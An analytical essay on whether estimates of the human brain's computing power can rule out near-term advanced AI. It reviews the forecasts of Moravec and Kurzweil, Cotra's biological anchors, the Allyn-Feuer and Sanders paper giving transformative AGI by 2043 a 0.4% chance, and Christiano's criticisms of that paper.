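# Can brain-based compute estimates rule out the near-term arrival of advanced AI?

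## What a compute floor claims and what it assumes

Some forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) start from the human brain. The forecaster estimates how much computation a brain performs, then extrapolates the falling price of computing to find the year when a computer that does as much becomes affordable. If AI needs at least that much computation to match people, the estimate is a compute floor, and that year is the earliest in which AI could match them. The approach is appealing because it seems to require only some neuroscience and a price trend, with no theory of intelligence, yet it might tell people whether they can ignore the possibility of very capable AI in the next few years.

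Compute means computing power, or the computation it performs. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single arithmetic step on two numbers. Amounts of compute are measured in FLOP, and rates in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Older forecasts use "operations" or "calculations" per second, which are vaguer units but close enough when the estimates themselves differ by orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

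Most of today's AI systems are neural networks. In training, a computer adjusts the numbers inside the network over many examples until its answers come out right. Training compute is the total FLOP this takes. Running the finished network, called inference, takes far less compute per use. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, gives the example of ResNet-152, an image classifier that uses about 10^10 FLOP to classify one picture but took about 10^19, a billion times more, to train. So a computer big enough to run a humanlike AI might be far too small to train one.

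### The forecasts of Moravec and Kurzweil

The argument grew out of a disagreement about whether computers were already fast enough for AI. In the 1970s Hans Moravec was writing a thesis at Stanford on a robot that could see. His adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, held that existing machines lacked only the right programs. Moravec's computer ran at about a million operations per second and took hours to match the views from two eyes, so he concluded that it was hopelessly underpowered.

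Moravec's best-known estimate of the computing power needed to match the human brain is in his 1988 book *Mind Children*, and he explains how he got it in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004). He took the retina, whose circuitry neuroscientists understood unusually well, and compared its detection of edges and motion with computer vision programs that did roughly the same job. The programs needed about 10^9 operations per second. Scaling up by the number of neurons gave 10^13 for the whole brain. Ten years later he scaled by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and got 10^14.

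Some readers will know Moravec's forecast as "strong AI around 2010", where strong AI means AI with general human-level ability. That version comes from *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021), in which a fictional Moravec makes the prediction. In his real book, Moravec gave 2010 as the date for the hardware, a $10 million supercomputer capable of 10^13 operations per second. He expected humanlike performance to take forty years, until 2028, and to run on a $10,000 personal computer, as he recalls in the preface to his next book, *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface* (1998). In earlier essays he had predicted ten years and then twenty. The date moved mostly because he assumed a smaller budget, which fell from a few billion dollars in 1974 to ten thousand in 1988, while his figure for the brain rose tenfold.

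The hardware half of the 1988 forecast did well. Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and, according to Moravec in 2004, measured them at over 10^13 operations per second. (Yudkowsky dates supercomputers of that speed to 2008, which looks too late, since Bostrom, in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, puts the fastest machine of December 1997 at 1.5 × 10^12 already.) Carlsmith's figures show that by 2020 a V100, a processor widely used for AI, offered about 10^14 FLOP/s for roughly $10,000. The pseudonymous writer Gwern (2026), in *30 Questions for Hans Moravec*, calls the forecast "remarkably accurate".

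The AI half of Moravec's forecast is not due until 2028. In a 2026 interview, he indicated that he thinks AI is broadly on track, according to *40年前他最早预测对了AI的发展，最近他终于又说话了* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu. He also admitted that he had been badly wrong about the method. He had expected people to write advanced AI as modular programs, and had not expected neural networks, which learn their abilities from data, to become able to pass a Turing test so quickly. (In a Turing test, a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation alone.) His forecast centred on robots that perceive and move like people, and robotics is still well behind the systems that write and reason.

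In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil multiplied 10^11 neurons by 1,000 connections each and by 200 calculations per second per connection to get 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, two thousand times Moravec's 1988 figure. He expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power around 2023. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, he halved his estimate to 10^16 and kept the date.

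Kurzweil never treated the hardware date as the date of AI. He called the hardware "necessary but not sufficient". In a 2001 reply to the critic Jaron Lanier, reproduced in the forum thread *Is Ray Kurzweil's prediction accuracy still being tracked?*, he put the $1,000 hardware at 2020 and the software at around 2030. In his 2005 book, he predicted that a computer would pass a Turing test by 2029. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) notes that Kurzweil argues that understanding of the brain is growing exponentially, but does not convert that growth into years or compare it with the growth of hardware, so his argument does not show that the software will be ready in time.

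The two halves of Kurzweil's forecast turned out the opposite way from Moravec's. The newsletter essay *Halfway to the Singularity* reports that, even on Kurzweil's own data, the computing that $1,000 could buy in 2023 was two orders of magnitude short of 10^16. That is only one newsletter's reading, but Carlsmith's price for the V100 also suggests a shortfall, at about 10^13 FLOP/s per $1,000 in 2020. The conversational ability that Kurzweil predicted for 2029 arrived early, if Moravec's remark about the Turing test is right.

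Neither record is a clean test of a floor. Machines with Moravec's 10^13 existed by 2004 and humanlike AI did not, which is awkward for anyone who expected the AI to follow quickly from the hardware. But a floor is only a minimum, so only AI that comes early can refute it. Kurzweil's case undermines his $1,000 price rather than the floor, though it resembles a refutation. The date when a given amount of compute becomes available depends on the buyer's budget, and the companies that build large language models spend far more than $1,000 on computing. At a budget of about $1 billion, the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku was already running at 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s in 2020, twenty times Kurzweil's figure for a brain.

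### Floors, ceilings and the dates they imply

Discussions of brain-based forecasts tend to conflate four claims about X, an amount of compute, and an AI with some stated ability. That ability might be passing a Turing test or something much more demanding. Much of the literature is about transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. A compute floor for one ability may not apply to another.

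| Claim | What it amounts to | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Compute floor | No such AI is possible with less than X | One such AI that used less |
| Compute ceiling | X is enough, given suitable software | A proof that no software could manage with X |
| Earliest date | No such AI before X is affordable | Such AI arriving sooner |
| Latest date | Such AI by the time X is affordable and the software is ready | Both conditions met, and still no such AI |

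A reliable floor, or earliest date, should use a low figure for the brain and assume that computers improve fast. A reliable latest date should use a high figure and assume that they improve slowly, and it also needs a forecast for the software. Kurzweil describes his 2 × 10^16 as "conservatively high", which is appropriate for showing that computers will be powerful enough but not for showing that AI cannot come earlier.

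Moravec's numbers have a similar problem. A diagram in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (1998) rates animals and people by the "smallest general-purpose computer needed to mimic their behavior", which describes a floor. But his evidence was that certain vision programs do the retina's job with 10^9 operations per second. If the comparison holds, 10^9 is enough, but a more efficient program might need only 10^8.

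Brain emulation most clearly shows the difference between sufficient and necessary compute. *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg, 2014) defines whole brain emulation as one-to-one modelling of the function of the entire brain. A machine scans a brain, researchers decode the circuitry, and a computer runs the result. Suppose an emulation kept pace with a living person on 10^18 FLOP/s. This would show that 10^18 FLOP/s is enough to run a mind, which is a very solid upper limit on the compute required. It would not show that 10^17 FLOP/s, or even 10^12, is too little, because an emulation copies what the brain does whether or not it contributes to thinking. Kurzweil, for example, holds that most of a neuron's complexity serves to keep the cell alive.

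Establishing a compute floor requires ruling out every design that would use less compute, including designs nobody has thought of. Carlsmith offers his best-supported range for the brain, 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, as evidence about how much compute would be enough. He writes that none of his methods is a direct guide to the minimum, because the most efficient way to do a task need not resemble the brain's way. He adds that it is generally easier to show that an amount is enough than that it is strictly required.

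Hardware does limit how soon brain emulation could arrive. In Sandberg's model, emulation requires sufficient computing power, scanning technology and neuroscience, so it arrives when the last of the three is ready. Hardware came last in 56% of his simulated futures and neuroscience in 35%. The model gives only a 2.4% chance of emulation before 2040, but that figure applies only to AI that copies a brain. Sandberg also notes that the hardware requirement assumes an emulation running in real time, and that a project willing to run a slower one could use less computing power and start sooner.

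### From the brain to an earliest date

A requirement stated as a rate can always give way like this, to anyone willing to wait. A total cannot. Since training takes so much more compute than a single use of the finished system, the total that matters for an earliest date is training compute, and a simple formula for its minimum is:

**minimum training compute = e × B × T**

B is the brain's rate of computation in FLOP/s, and T is the time a person spends learning, in seconds. Their product is the total computation a brain performs while growing up. The last term, e, is the share of that computation that AI needs. It is 1 if AI needs all of it, and 0.01 if engineers could get the same ability with a hundredth of it. This share has to account for any saving, whether from doing each second's work with less computation or from learning in fewer seconds.

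If B is 10^15 FLOP/s, T is 10^9 seconds (about 32 years) and e is 1, the minimum is 10^15 × 10^9 = 10^24 FLOP. If e is 0.01, the minimum drops to 10^22 FLOP. If e stays at 1 but the brain computes at 10^17 FLOP/s, the minimum rises to 10^26 FLOP.

The earliest date is then the year when affordable compute reaches the product. The table below shows how many of Carlsmith's V100 processors, at 2020 prices, would complete each compute total in 10^7 seconds, or just under four months. It includes only the price of the chips and assumes that they never sit idle, which no real training run achieves.

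| e | B (FLOP/s) | Minimum training compute (FLOP) | V100s needed | Price of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10^15 | 10^22 | 10 | $100,000 |
| 1 | 10^15 | 10^24 | 1,000 | $10 million |
| 1 | 10^17 | 10^26 | 100,000 | $1 billion |

Two of the three terms, B and T, have at least some measurements behind them. Neuroscientists can argue about B with data, and T is roughly the length of an upbringing, but there is almost nothing to measure for e. Yudkowsky argues in his essay that the compute needed to build an AI depends on how much its builders understand about cognition and algorithms, and "about this we know almost nothing". Because e falls as methods improve, a compute floor for AI in the next five years has to hold only for the methods people could have by then. Such a floor is easier to defend than one for all time, but it still requires assumptions about research that nobody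 has done yet.

Moravec and Kurzweil used only B. They forecast when a computer could run something like a brain, and did not estimate the compute needed to train it. Carlsmith points out that a forecast based on training requirements at least begins to account for the difficulty of making the software, because training uses computation and data to produce software that nobody would otherwise know how to write. His colleague Ajeya Cotra built such a forecast, and one of its several estimates is B × T, called the lifetime anchor.

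Kurzweil thought errors in the formula matter little. Because computing improves exponentially, he wrote, estimates of the brain that are wrong by orders of magnitude shift the date by "a relatively small number of years"; he put a factor of 100 at about six years. *The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991) gives a slower trend of a thousandfold every twenty years, at which a factor of 100 takes about thirteen years. The floors in the table span a factor of 10,000, which is twelve years at Kurzweil's pace and twenty-seven at Moravec's. That difference hardly matters for whether AI will come this century, but the lowest and highest floors could lead to opposite answers about the next five years.

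### Weak assumptions and informative bounds

People call the assumptions behind a compute floor weak, and they can mean two quite different things by it.

An assumption can be weak in the sense that it is undemanding. For example, "AI needs at least a hundredth of the brain's computation" is a weaker assumption than "AI needs all of it", and is therefore more likely to be true. Mathematicians use "weak" this way as praise, because a result that follows from weak assumptions is a strong result. In the formula, a weak assumption is a low value of e or B. A low value makes the floor more likely to be correct, but it also lowers the floor, which moves the earliest date closer to the present or into the past.

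An assumption can also be weak because little supports it. Setting e at 1 gives a high floor and a late date, but the only support for it is how the brain happens to work. A single working AI that used less compute would lower the floor.

Cutting e from 1 to 0.01 makes the claim strictly easier to satisfy. But if nobody has a reason to think the limit is a hundredth rather than a ten-thousandth, the lower number is still a guess.

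A true floor is useful only if it is also informative, meaning that it excludes dates a reader would otherwise have taken seriously. In the 1970s even a very low floor was informative. Moravec's estimate for the brain was then about 10^12 operations per second, and the computers available to AI researchers performed 10^6. Even if AI needed only one percent of the brain's computation, those machines would have been ten thousand times too slow. McCarthy thought they were fast enough, so the floor contradicted what a serious person believed.

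Some serious people now expect advanced AI soon. jefftk (2026), in *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects an intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which AI designs better AI, to start in 2027. The economist John Quiggin is unpersuaded, and jokes in the subtitle of *The Singularity has been postponed* (2026) that superhuman AI, like fusion power, is 20 years away. A sound argument that an intelligence explosion cannot happen before 2035 would contradict the group's forecast but not Quiggin's view. A floor that puts the earliest date at 2015 might be correct, but it would give neither the group nor Quiggin a reason to change their view.

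## The case that brain compute excludes near-term AI

To contradict forecasts of advanced AI within a few years, a compute floor has to be high. That takes a large figure for the brain and some reason to think that AI cannot get by on much less. The most thorough attempt is by Ari Allyn-Feuer, who directs AI products at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders, a semiconductor physicist by training who was working at OpenAI. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, put the chance of "transformative AGI" by 2043 at 0.4%. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do roughly the full range of things people can do.)

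### What the 0.4% refers to

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote the paper for a contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy, which used a demanding definition of AGI. The AI must be able to learn nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks quickly and affordably, and do them at roughly human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders take this to mean systems working at scale by 2043, for at most $25 per hour of human-equivalent work. The $25 has to pay for running the AI, a share of its training, and a robot body if the job needs one. They meant the price to be generous, since about 90% of the world's workers earn less.

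Much impressive AI would fail this test. The paper's examples include AI that is as intelligent as people and writes best-selling books and well-cited scientific papers, but needs too much computing power to be cheap. In the forum discussion, Sanders wrote that the odds of AGI by 2043 are "much, much higher" than those of transformative AGI. So the 0.4% is not an estimate for transformative AI in the usual sense, because AI could change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did even if it cost more than hiring a cleaner.

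The price limit keeps developers from getting around a minimum compute rate by running the AI more slowly. A machine that runs at a tenth of the speed needs ten hours to do an hour's work, so the work costs about as much as before.

The forecast is a product of ten probabilities, each conditional on the steps before it.

| Step | Probability by 2043 |
|---|---|
| People invent the algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% |
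| They find a way for AGI to learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 per human-equivalent hour | 16% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| Delay prompted by AI itself does not | 90% |
| War does not | 70% |
| Pandemics do not | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not | 95% |

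The third step is the one that rests on the brain, and it has the lowest probability of the ten.

### From the brain to $25 an hour

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders start from Cotra's estimate of 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s. As they describe it, Cotra assumes the brain has about 10^15 synapses (the connections between neurons), each firing about once a second, counts each firing as one FLOP, and adds a tenfold margin. They think the estimate is far too low, for two reasons.

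One argument for a high estimate of the brain's compute is that neurons are complicated. A synapse contains hundreds of proteins, which proponents think would be unnecessary if it only did the job of a single number in an artificial network. They also cite an experiment by Beniaguev and colleagues, who trained an artificial network to predict when a single cortical neuron would fire and found that it needed about 1,000 artificial neurons. Proponents therefore raise their estimate by a factor of about 1,000.

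They multiply the estimate by another 100 because, on their account, a neuron also computes when it stays silent. It can fire about 100 times a second, so they count about 100 decisions a second, including those not to fire. Counting only the firings would be like measuring a file's size by counting its 1s and ignoring its 0s. The two corrections raise their estimate for the brain to 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s, at least a thousand times the top of Carlsmith's best-supported range.

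They then estimate what that much computation would cost, assuming that an H100, Nvidia's leading AI processor in 2023, does about 10^15 useful FLOP/s and rents for $2.50 an hour in bulk. A machine with the brain's 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s would therefore cost $250,000 to $2.5 million an hour. To reach $25 an hour, the cost would have to fall by four to five orders of magnitude. They settle on at least five because running the AI can use only part of the $25.

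Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think better hardware will not be enough. They expect computation per dollar to improve by a factor of 10 to 100, which leaves a gap of three or four orders of magnitude. Closing it requires AI that needs much less computation than a brain. They are more than 99% sure that if AGI at human cost exists by 2043, it will have closed the gap this way.

So they do not treat the brain's computation as a strict minimum for AI. They apply a ratio like e, the share of the brain's computation that AI needs, to running costs, and say they do not know its value. It could be low, because an AI working in a call centre does not need a sense of smell or athletic reflexes, and because AI can learn from words, which are already a compressed description of the world. It could also be high, because engineers still struggle to match muscles or photosynthesis, and early versions of a technology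 are usually wasteful. That leaves little reason to expect the first AGIs to be more efficient than brains, which evolved over a very long time. They divide the possibilities into ten bands, mostly a factor of ten wide, and give each a 10% chance. The bands run from 10^16 FLOP/s or less, a hundred-thousandth of a brain, to 10^25 or more.

The 16% comes from combining this spread with their forecast for hardware:

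- They give a 50% chance to hardware that is ten times more cost-effective. Only the lowest band then comes in under $25, which contributes 5 percentage points.
- They give a 40% chance to a hundredfold improvement. Two bands are then cheap enough, contributing 8 points.
- Larger improvements have a combined chance of 8% and add between 2 and 3 points.

This argument is better than simply claiming that AI must match the brain. It allows for the possibility that AI could need a hundred thousand times less compute than a brain, and cheap AGI by 2043 is still unlikely under it, so a single surprising invention would not refute it.

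The 16% probability for this step is sensitive to where the bands are centred, though. Each band has the same probability, so every tenfold cut in the brain estimate adds ten percentage points. Undoing both corrections would return the estimate to Cotra's 10^15 to 10^16 and raise the probability to about 66%. The 16% also counts combinations that cost almost exactly $25 as failures, and counting them as successes would raise it to about 26%.

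### How much of the conclusion rests on the brain

The table below changes only the probability for the brain step, except in the last column, which also assumes that chip and electricity production is certain to be sufficient. The two steps are connected because AI that needs less computation also needs fewer chips. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders name the amount of computing and power required as the largest uncertainty in the production step.

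| Probability of the brain step | Total | Total if production is also certain |
|---|---|---|
| 16% (their figure) | 0.40% | 0.9% |
| 50% | 1.25% | 2.7% |
| 100% | 2.50% | 5.4% |

Someone who rejects everything in the paper about brains, and is certain that AGI will be cheap to run, still gets a probability of 2.5% from the other nine steps. The contest's judges had started with probabilities between about 10% and 45%. The brain step makes the total about six times smaller, more than any other step, but the other nine together account for most of the gap between the judges' probabilities and the paper's.

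The brain step alone leaves a 16% chance that AGI will be cheap enough by 2043. That is a reason to think it unlikely, but few people would ignore a one-in-six chance of something that important. The extreme confidence comes from multiplying that 16% by the other nine probabilities, most of which have nothing to do with how much the brain computes.

### Objections and replies

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano wrote the longest criticism in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion. Sanders wrote the replies described here.

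Christiano was most sceptical of the figure for the brain. He calculated that it implies one to ten million FLOP every time a synapse fires. (This fits a brain with 10^14 synapses. With the paper's 10^15, it would be a tenth as much, which is still enormous.) Artificial networks use only a few FLOP per connection. If real synapses did that much useful work, artificial networks should be very bad at anything brains do well, but they match people on many measurable tests of vision, using a tiny fraction of the compute that the paper's figure would assign to the visual cortex. Christiano was also unconvinced by the argument from proteins, because synapses do a lot besides computing.

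Sanders answered that he and Allyn-Feuer do not believe AI must simulate neurons precisely, and that AI is already far better than people at some tasks. This fairly describes the paper, which gives a 50% chance to AGI that needs less computation than a brain. Christiano conceded that part of his criticism had overlooked this. But in this reply Sanders did not defend the estimate of 10^20 to 10^21, which determines where the ten bands lie. If artificial networks see as well as people do with a millionth of the computation, the bands are probably too high, at least for vision.

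Christiano then proposed a test using self-driving cars. The paper gives a 60% chance that the necessary algorithms will be developed and, on his reading, a 20% chance that AGI could run on 10^17 FLOP/s. Together these imply only a 12% chance that by 2043 anyone will be able to match a brain using that much computation. Driving uses a good deal of the brain, including perception, prediction and control. If it takes a tenth of the brain, the equivalent figure for driving is 10^16 FLOP/s. Christiano thought that the self-driving cars of 2023 ran on about 10^14, so anyone who believed the paper's numbers should have been very surprised if those cars could drive at all. Yet Allyn-Feuer and Sanders use the slow progress of self-driving as evidence that AI still lacks the right algorithms. If the cars had only a hundredth of the computation they needed, their failures would be very weak evidence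 about algorithms.

Sanders called this an excellent argument and said that perhaps they should change their estimate, though he was reluctant to. Self-driving cars in 2023 still struggled with crowded parking lots, heavy snow and firefighters waving them past a burning vehicle, and he thought handling these might take orders of magnitude more computation. He later applied the paper's method to driving. If driving takes 1% of a brain, or 10^18 to 10^19 FLOP/s, with an uncertainty of four orders of magnitude either way, the range is 10^14 to 10^23 FLOP/s, so cars that drove on 10^14 would be surprising but not shocking.

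That reply has a drawback, because a range that wide is hard to contradict but also rules out very little.

Sanders also conceded that the paper should have modelled how the computation needed for AGI falls over time. This matters for a forecast with a deadline because twenty years of better methods could lower the requirement by several of the ten bands.

Christiano also objected to multiplying the steps' probabilities at all, because algorithms, chips and robots can compensate for one another. Very efficient algorithms would make up for mediocre chips, and a clever enough AI could manage with clumsy robots. He compared the paper's method to estimating the chance that the sum of five random quantities is above average by calculating the chance that all five are. If each quantity is equally likely to be above or below its average, that method gives 1 in 32, or about 3%, when the right answer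 is 50%. Sanders replied that the probabilities are conditional, so each already assumes success in the earlier steps. Christiano did not think that answered the objection, and he seems right. Conditioning accounts for success in one step making success in another more likely, but not for success in one step making another unnecessary.

Another commenter pointed out that the chain includes five ways for progress to derail and no equivalent ways for it to speed up. The commenter suggested three: an international race, breakthroughs made by an expensive early AGI, and an investment boom. Giving each a 5% chance of putting the world on track raised the total from 0.4% to about 14%, a far larger increase than removing the brain step produces. Sanders agreed that including such scenarios leads to "much higher numbers" and called it "very reasonable to do so".

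Near the end of the exchange, Sanders suggested that he and Christiano differed over how much AI would speed up its own development, and Christiano agreed. This was probably their most important disagreement. If AI can automate research while it is still too expensive or too clumsy for most jobs, the $25 limit excludes very little of what people worry about. The paper answers that research depends on money, factories and slow experiments as well as intelligence, and that earlier technologies that helped improve themselves, such as computer chips, never caused a sudden leap.

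### A narrower floor for perception and movement

A more modest version of the view would apply the floor only to the things brains do best. It could draw on *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil 2024), an essay by Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI. The essay starts from the observation that formal reasoning is easy for computers while perception and movement are hard, and that the reverse is true for people. Moravec's explanation was that natural selection has been improving eyesight and balance for hundreds of millions of years, whereas abstract reasoning is recent.

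Erdil argues that the brain must have better algorithms than leading AI systems, at least for some tasks. He estimates that the brain performs 10^14 to 10^16 FLOP/s, or 10^23 to 10^25 FLOP over the first thirty years of life. Leading AI systems already match or exceed that total, and they learn from far more data. If their algorithms were as good as the brain's, he reasons, they would already be superhuman.

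Evolution cannot have supplied these by writing knowledge directly into the brain, because the human genome is far too small to specify 100 trillion connections. But it could improve the brain's design and its way of learning. Erdil expects the improvement to be greatest in skills that are both old and important for survival, namely perception and movement. Communication is old too, but an animal gains little from being good at it if its companions are not. He therefore expects AI to automate much of mathematics, research and software engineering before it can do the work of plumbers, car mechanics and surgeons.

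Erdil's argument gives the best available reason to expect the brain's computation to be a floor for some tasks, though he does not say it is a floor for any. If evolution has spent that long making vision and movement efficient, engineers may not find a way to do them with a thousandth of the computation. In the formula, e might be close to 1 for a plumber's manual work and far below 1 for a mathematician's proofs. The argument still has a gap, because evolution selects for animals that survive on limited food, which is not the same as minimising FLOP. Erdil also notes that long selection produces a much better design only if one is possible.

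If Erdil's figure for the brain is right, the narrower floor doesn't exclude anything by itself either. At the 2023 chip prices that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders use, 10^14 FLOP/s costs 25 cents an hour and 10^16 costs $25. A robot with as much compute as a human brain would already have been within their limit, leaving aside the cost of its body and training. Ruling out capable robots in the near future would require combining Erdil's argument about evolution with a brain estimate near 10^20 FLOP/s, a figure Erdil rejects.

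The evolutionary story has critics too. According to *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, an essay on the site AI as Normal Technology, nobody has tested the paradox. Many tasks are easy for both people and computers, such as tic-tac-toe, or hard for both, such as predicting hit songs. AI researchers mostly ignore these tasks. That leaves the tasks where people and computers differ, so it is no surprise that they seem to show a pattern. The essay also questions whether reasoning is a separate, recent skill that AI could acquire without the older abilities beneath it.

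The selection objection is a good argument against treating the paradox as a general law. It is weaker against Erdil's prediction, which is about particular kinds of work and whose truth doesn't depend on how anyone samples tasks. AI's recent results in mathematics fit his ordering, but they also fit the essay's alternative explanation, that AI does well where it can get quick and accurate feedback on its answers, such as when a computer checks a proof.

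*Fact checking Moravec's paradox* gives a more damaging example from computer vision. People once cited vision as a standard case of the paradox, and because it is an ancient, heavily selected skill, the brain ought to perform it with close to the minimum computation needed. Performance at recognising objects jumped around 2012, when researchers began running neural networks on graphics processors. Most of the scientific ideas dated from the 1980s, and more computation made the difference. Vision did therefore need a certain amount of computation, but far less than 10^20 FLOP/s.

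Driving is a similar case. Driverless cars and trucks now use public roads, and the essay describes self-driving cars as already much safer than human drivers. Getting there took more than fifteen years from Waymo's first public road tests, so Allyn-Feuer and Sanders were right that it would be slow. But if the cars' computers run at close to the 10^14 FLOP/s that Christiano mentioned, or even a hundred times faster, driving needs far less than a tenth of the compute of a 10^20 FLOP/s brain. Sanders said in 2023 that he would raise his estimate for AGI if, by 2030, cars were superhuman by many measures besides crash rates, and raise it a lot if they could quickly learn to drive in new countries. A good safety record only partly meets those conditions.

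Robots that work with their hands are further behind, as Erdil would predict. Playing soccer is still among the essay's examples of tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI. A shortage of computation is only one possible reason, and people who know the problem tend to mention others. Sanders has pointed to the slow cycle of trying something in the real world, collecting data and retraining. He said that self-driving cars learn more slowly than teenagers because of imperfect simulations and the cost of finding out what counts as a mistake, and that this was partly why more processors would not fix the problem overnight.

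The clearest case is OpenWorm, a project described by Allyn-Feuer and Sanders. It has spent over a decade trying to simulate a nematode whose 302 neurons have all been mapped, and as of 2023 the simulated worm could not crawl or eat. Even at their paper's rate of compute per neuron, simulating all 302 would take less than 1% of one H100's compute capacity.

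## The case that brain comparisons limit the dates loosely

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders started from one figure for the brain's compute and asked when AI would be cheap to run. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, instead used six comparisons with biology to estimate how much compute it would take to train transformative AI (TAI) with the methods of 2020. She gave each comparison a probability, then estimated when somebody could afford that much compute. The result is a probability for every year, with no earliest date. If AI needs a lot of compute, it probably won't arrive very soon, and if even her largest totals become affordable this century, it probably won't arrive much later than that.

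### The six anchors

Cotra calls each comparison an anchor. Each weight in the table is her probability that the minimum compute needed is roughly what that anchor predicts.

| Anchor | What it assumes about training | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | It resembles a person growing up | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short-horizon network | A brain-sized network gets feedback within seconds or minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
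| Genome | The network has as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium-horizon network | Feedback takes hours or days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long-horizon network | Feedback takes months or years | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | It repeats the work of all animal brains since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | Even evolution's total is too low | – | 10% |

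(The much-read summary by Epoch AI swaps the weights of the short- and long-horizon anchors and gives their medians as about 10^32 and 10^37.)

The three network anchors have 65% of the weight between them. They start from Cotra's central estimate for the brain, 10^15 FLOP/s, and multiply it by ten in case engineers' designs are less efficient than nature's. The training total is then:

**training compute = F × H × N**

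F is the compute the model uses for each second of experience, about 10^16 FLOP. H is the horizon, the number of seconds of experience before the model gets useful feedback. N is the number of times it needs this feedback, which grows with the size of the model. Cotra's totals imply that N is around 10^14. With a typical short horizon of 32 seconds, that gives 10^16 × 32 × 10^14, or about 3 × 10^31 FLOP. With a horizon of one year, it gives about 3 × 10^37 FLOP. Both totals are within a factor of about three of her medians.

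In the earlier formula, e × B × T, a person's upbringing came to 10^24 FLOP. Cotra's short-horizon anchor therefore amounts to setting e at ten million. She puts most of her probability on AI needing vastly more computation than a brain performs while growing up.

The horizon accounts for most of the spread, and Cotra calls it her biggest source of uncertainty. A model that predicts the next word of a text gets feedback at once, whereas someone who starts a company may wait years for it. Her argument for long horizons is that transformative AI would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do, and the usual training methods fall far short of that. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 trained on about 3,000 years' worth of reading and was still much less useful than a person in nearly every job that uses language. Developers may therefore have to train a model to learn well, and it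 could take months or years of experience to tell which of two models learns better. Natural selection involved the same delay, since it acted on differences between animals only over whole generations.

There are also good reasons to expect shorter horizons. People can reward a model for steps that usually lead to good results, as parents reward children for doing homework. Many long decisions break into short pieces of reasoning. A skill learned on small problems may carry over to big ones, as the rules of arithmetic do. Cotra found that different intuitions about these questions were an important reason the people she spoke to disagreed about dates.

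### How the lifetime anchor rose from 10^24 to 10^28

The lifetime anchor matters most for near-term AI because it gives the lowest estimate in Cotra's range. Its raw value, 10^24 FLOP, is only about ten times the compute used to train AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft and cost around $1 million to train. Cotra thought 10^24 was too low and raised it in two steps.

Cotra first multiplied the estimate by about 1,000, to 10^27. One reason was Christiano's finding that human-made things tend to cost three to five orders of magnitude more to manufacture than their natural counterparts. Another was that AI needs far more data than people do. AlphaStar played for the equivalent of 10,000 human lifetimes. Cotra also thought that babies might be born with useful expectations about faces, objects and language, which a computer would have to learn. She writes that she chose the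 factor of 1,000 "somewhat arbitrarily", and she put a very wide spread around it.

The second step used the fact that nobody had yet built transformative AI. If 10^23 FLOP were enough, AlphaStar's developers or someone else would probably have built it already, so Cotra set the probability of any requirement below that to zero. She also reduced the probability of requirements between 10^23 and 10^27 FLOP, with smaller reductions towards the top of the range, reasoning that rich companies would already have paid for such training if they expected it to work. This raised the median to about 10^28 FLOP.

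At 10^17 FLOP per dollar, a price Cotra calls optimistic for 2020, the compute for the raw anchor would have cost $10 million and the compute for the adjusted one $100 billion. Many companies could have afforded $10 million in 2020, but probably none would have spent $100 billion. The adjustments therefore account for nearly everything the lifetime anchor rules out.

Some of the support for brain comparisons is evidence from past systems. AlphaStar used 10^23 FLOP and did not transform the world. Google's language model PaLM later used 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, according to Epoch AI. That is more than the unadjusted estimate of the computation a brain does during a human upbringing, yet PaLM wasn't transformative either. This supports Cotra's view that the methods of the time needed more computation than that.

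The factor of 1,000 is mostly judgment. Christiano's comparison is about physical artifacts, and it applies only if training an AI is like manufacturing a physical artifact. The figures on data are measurements, but a model can take in far more data than a person and still use less compute, because it may use much less on each piece. GPT-3 was trained on about a hundred lifetimes' worth of text. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective on the report, puts the compute for that training at about 10^23 FLOP. That is a tenth of what Cotra's figures give for one human lifetime.

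The market argument is good evidence about the amounts of compute that developers had tried, but for larger amounts it is evidence only of what companies expected. Those companies could have been wrong in 2020 about the value of bigger models, and the heavy spending on data centers since then suggests that many were.

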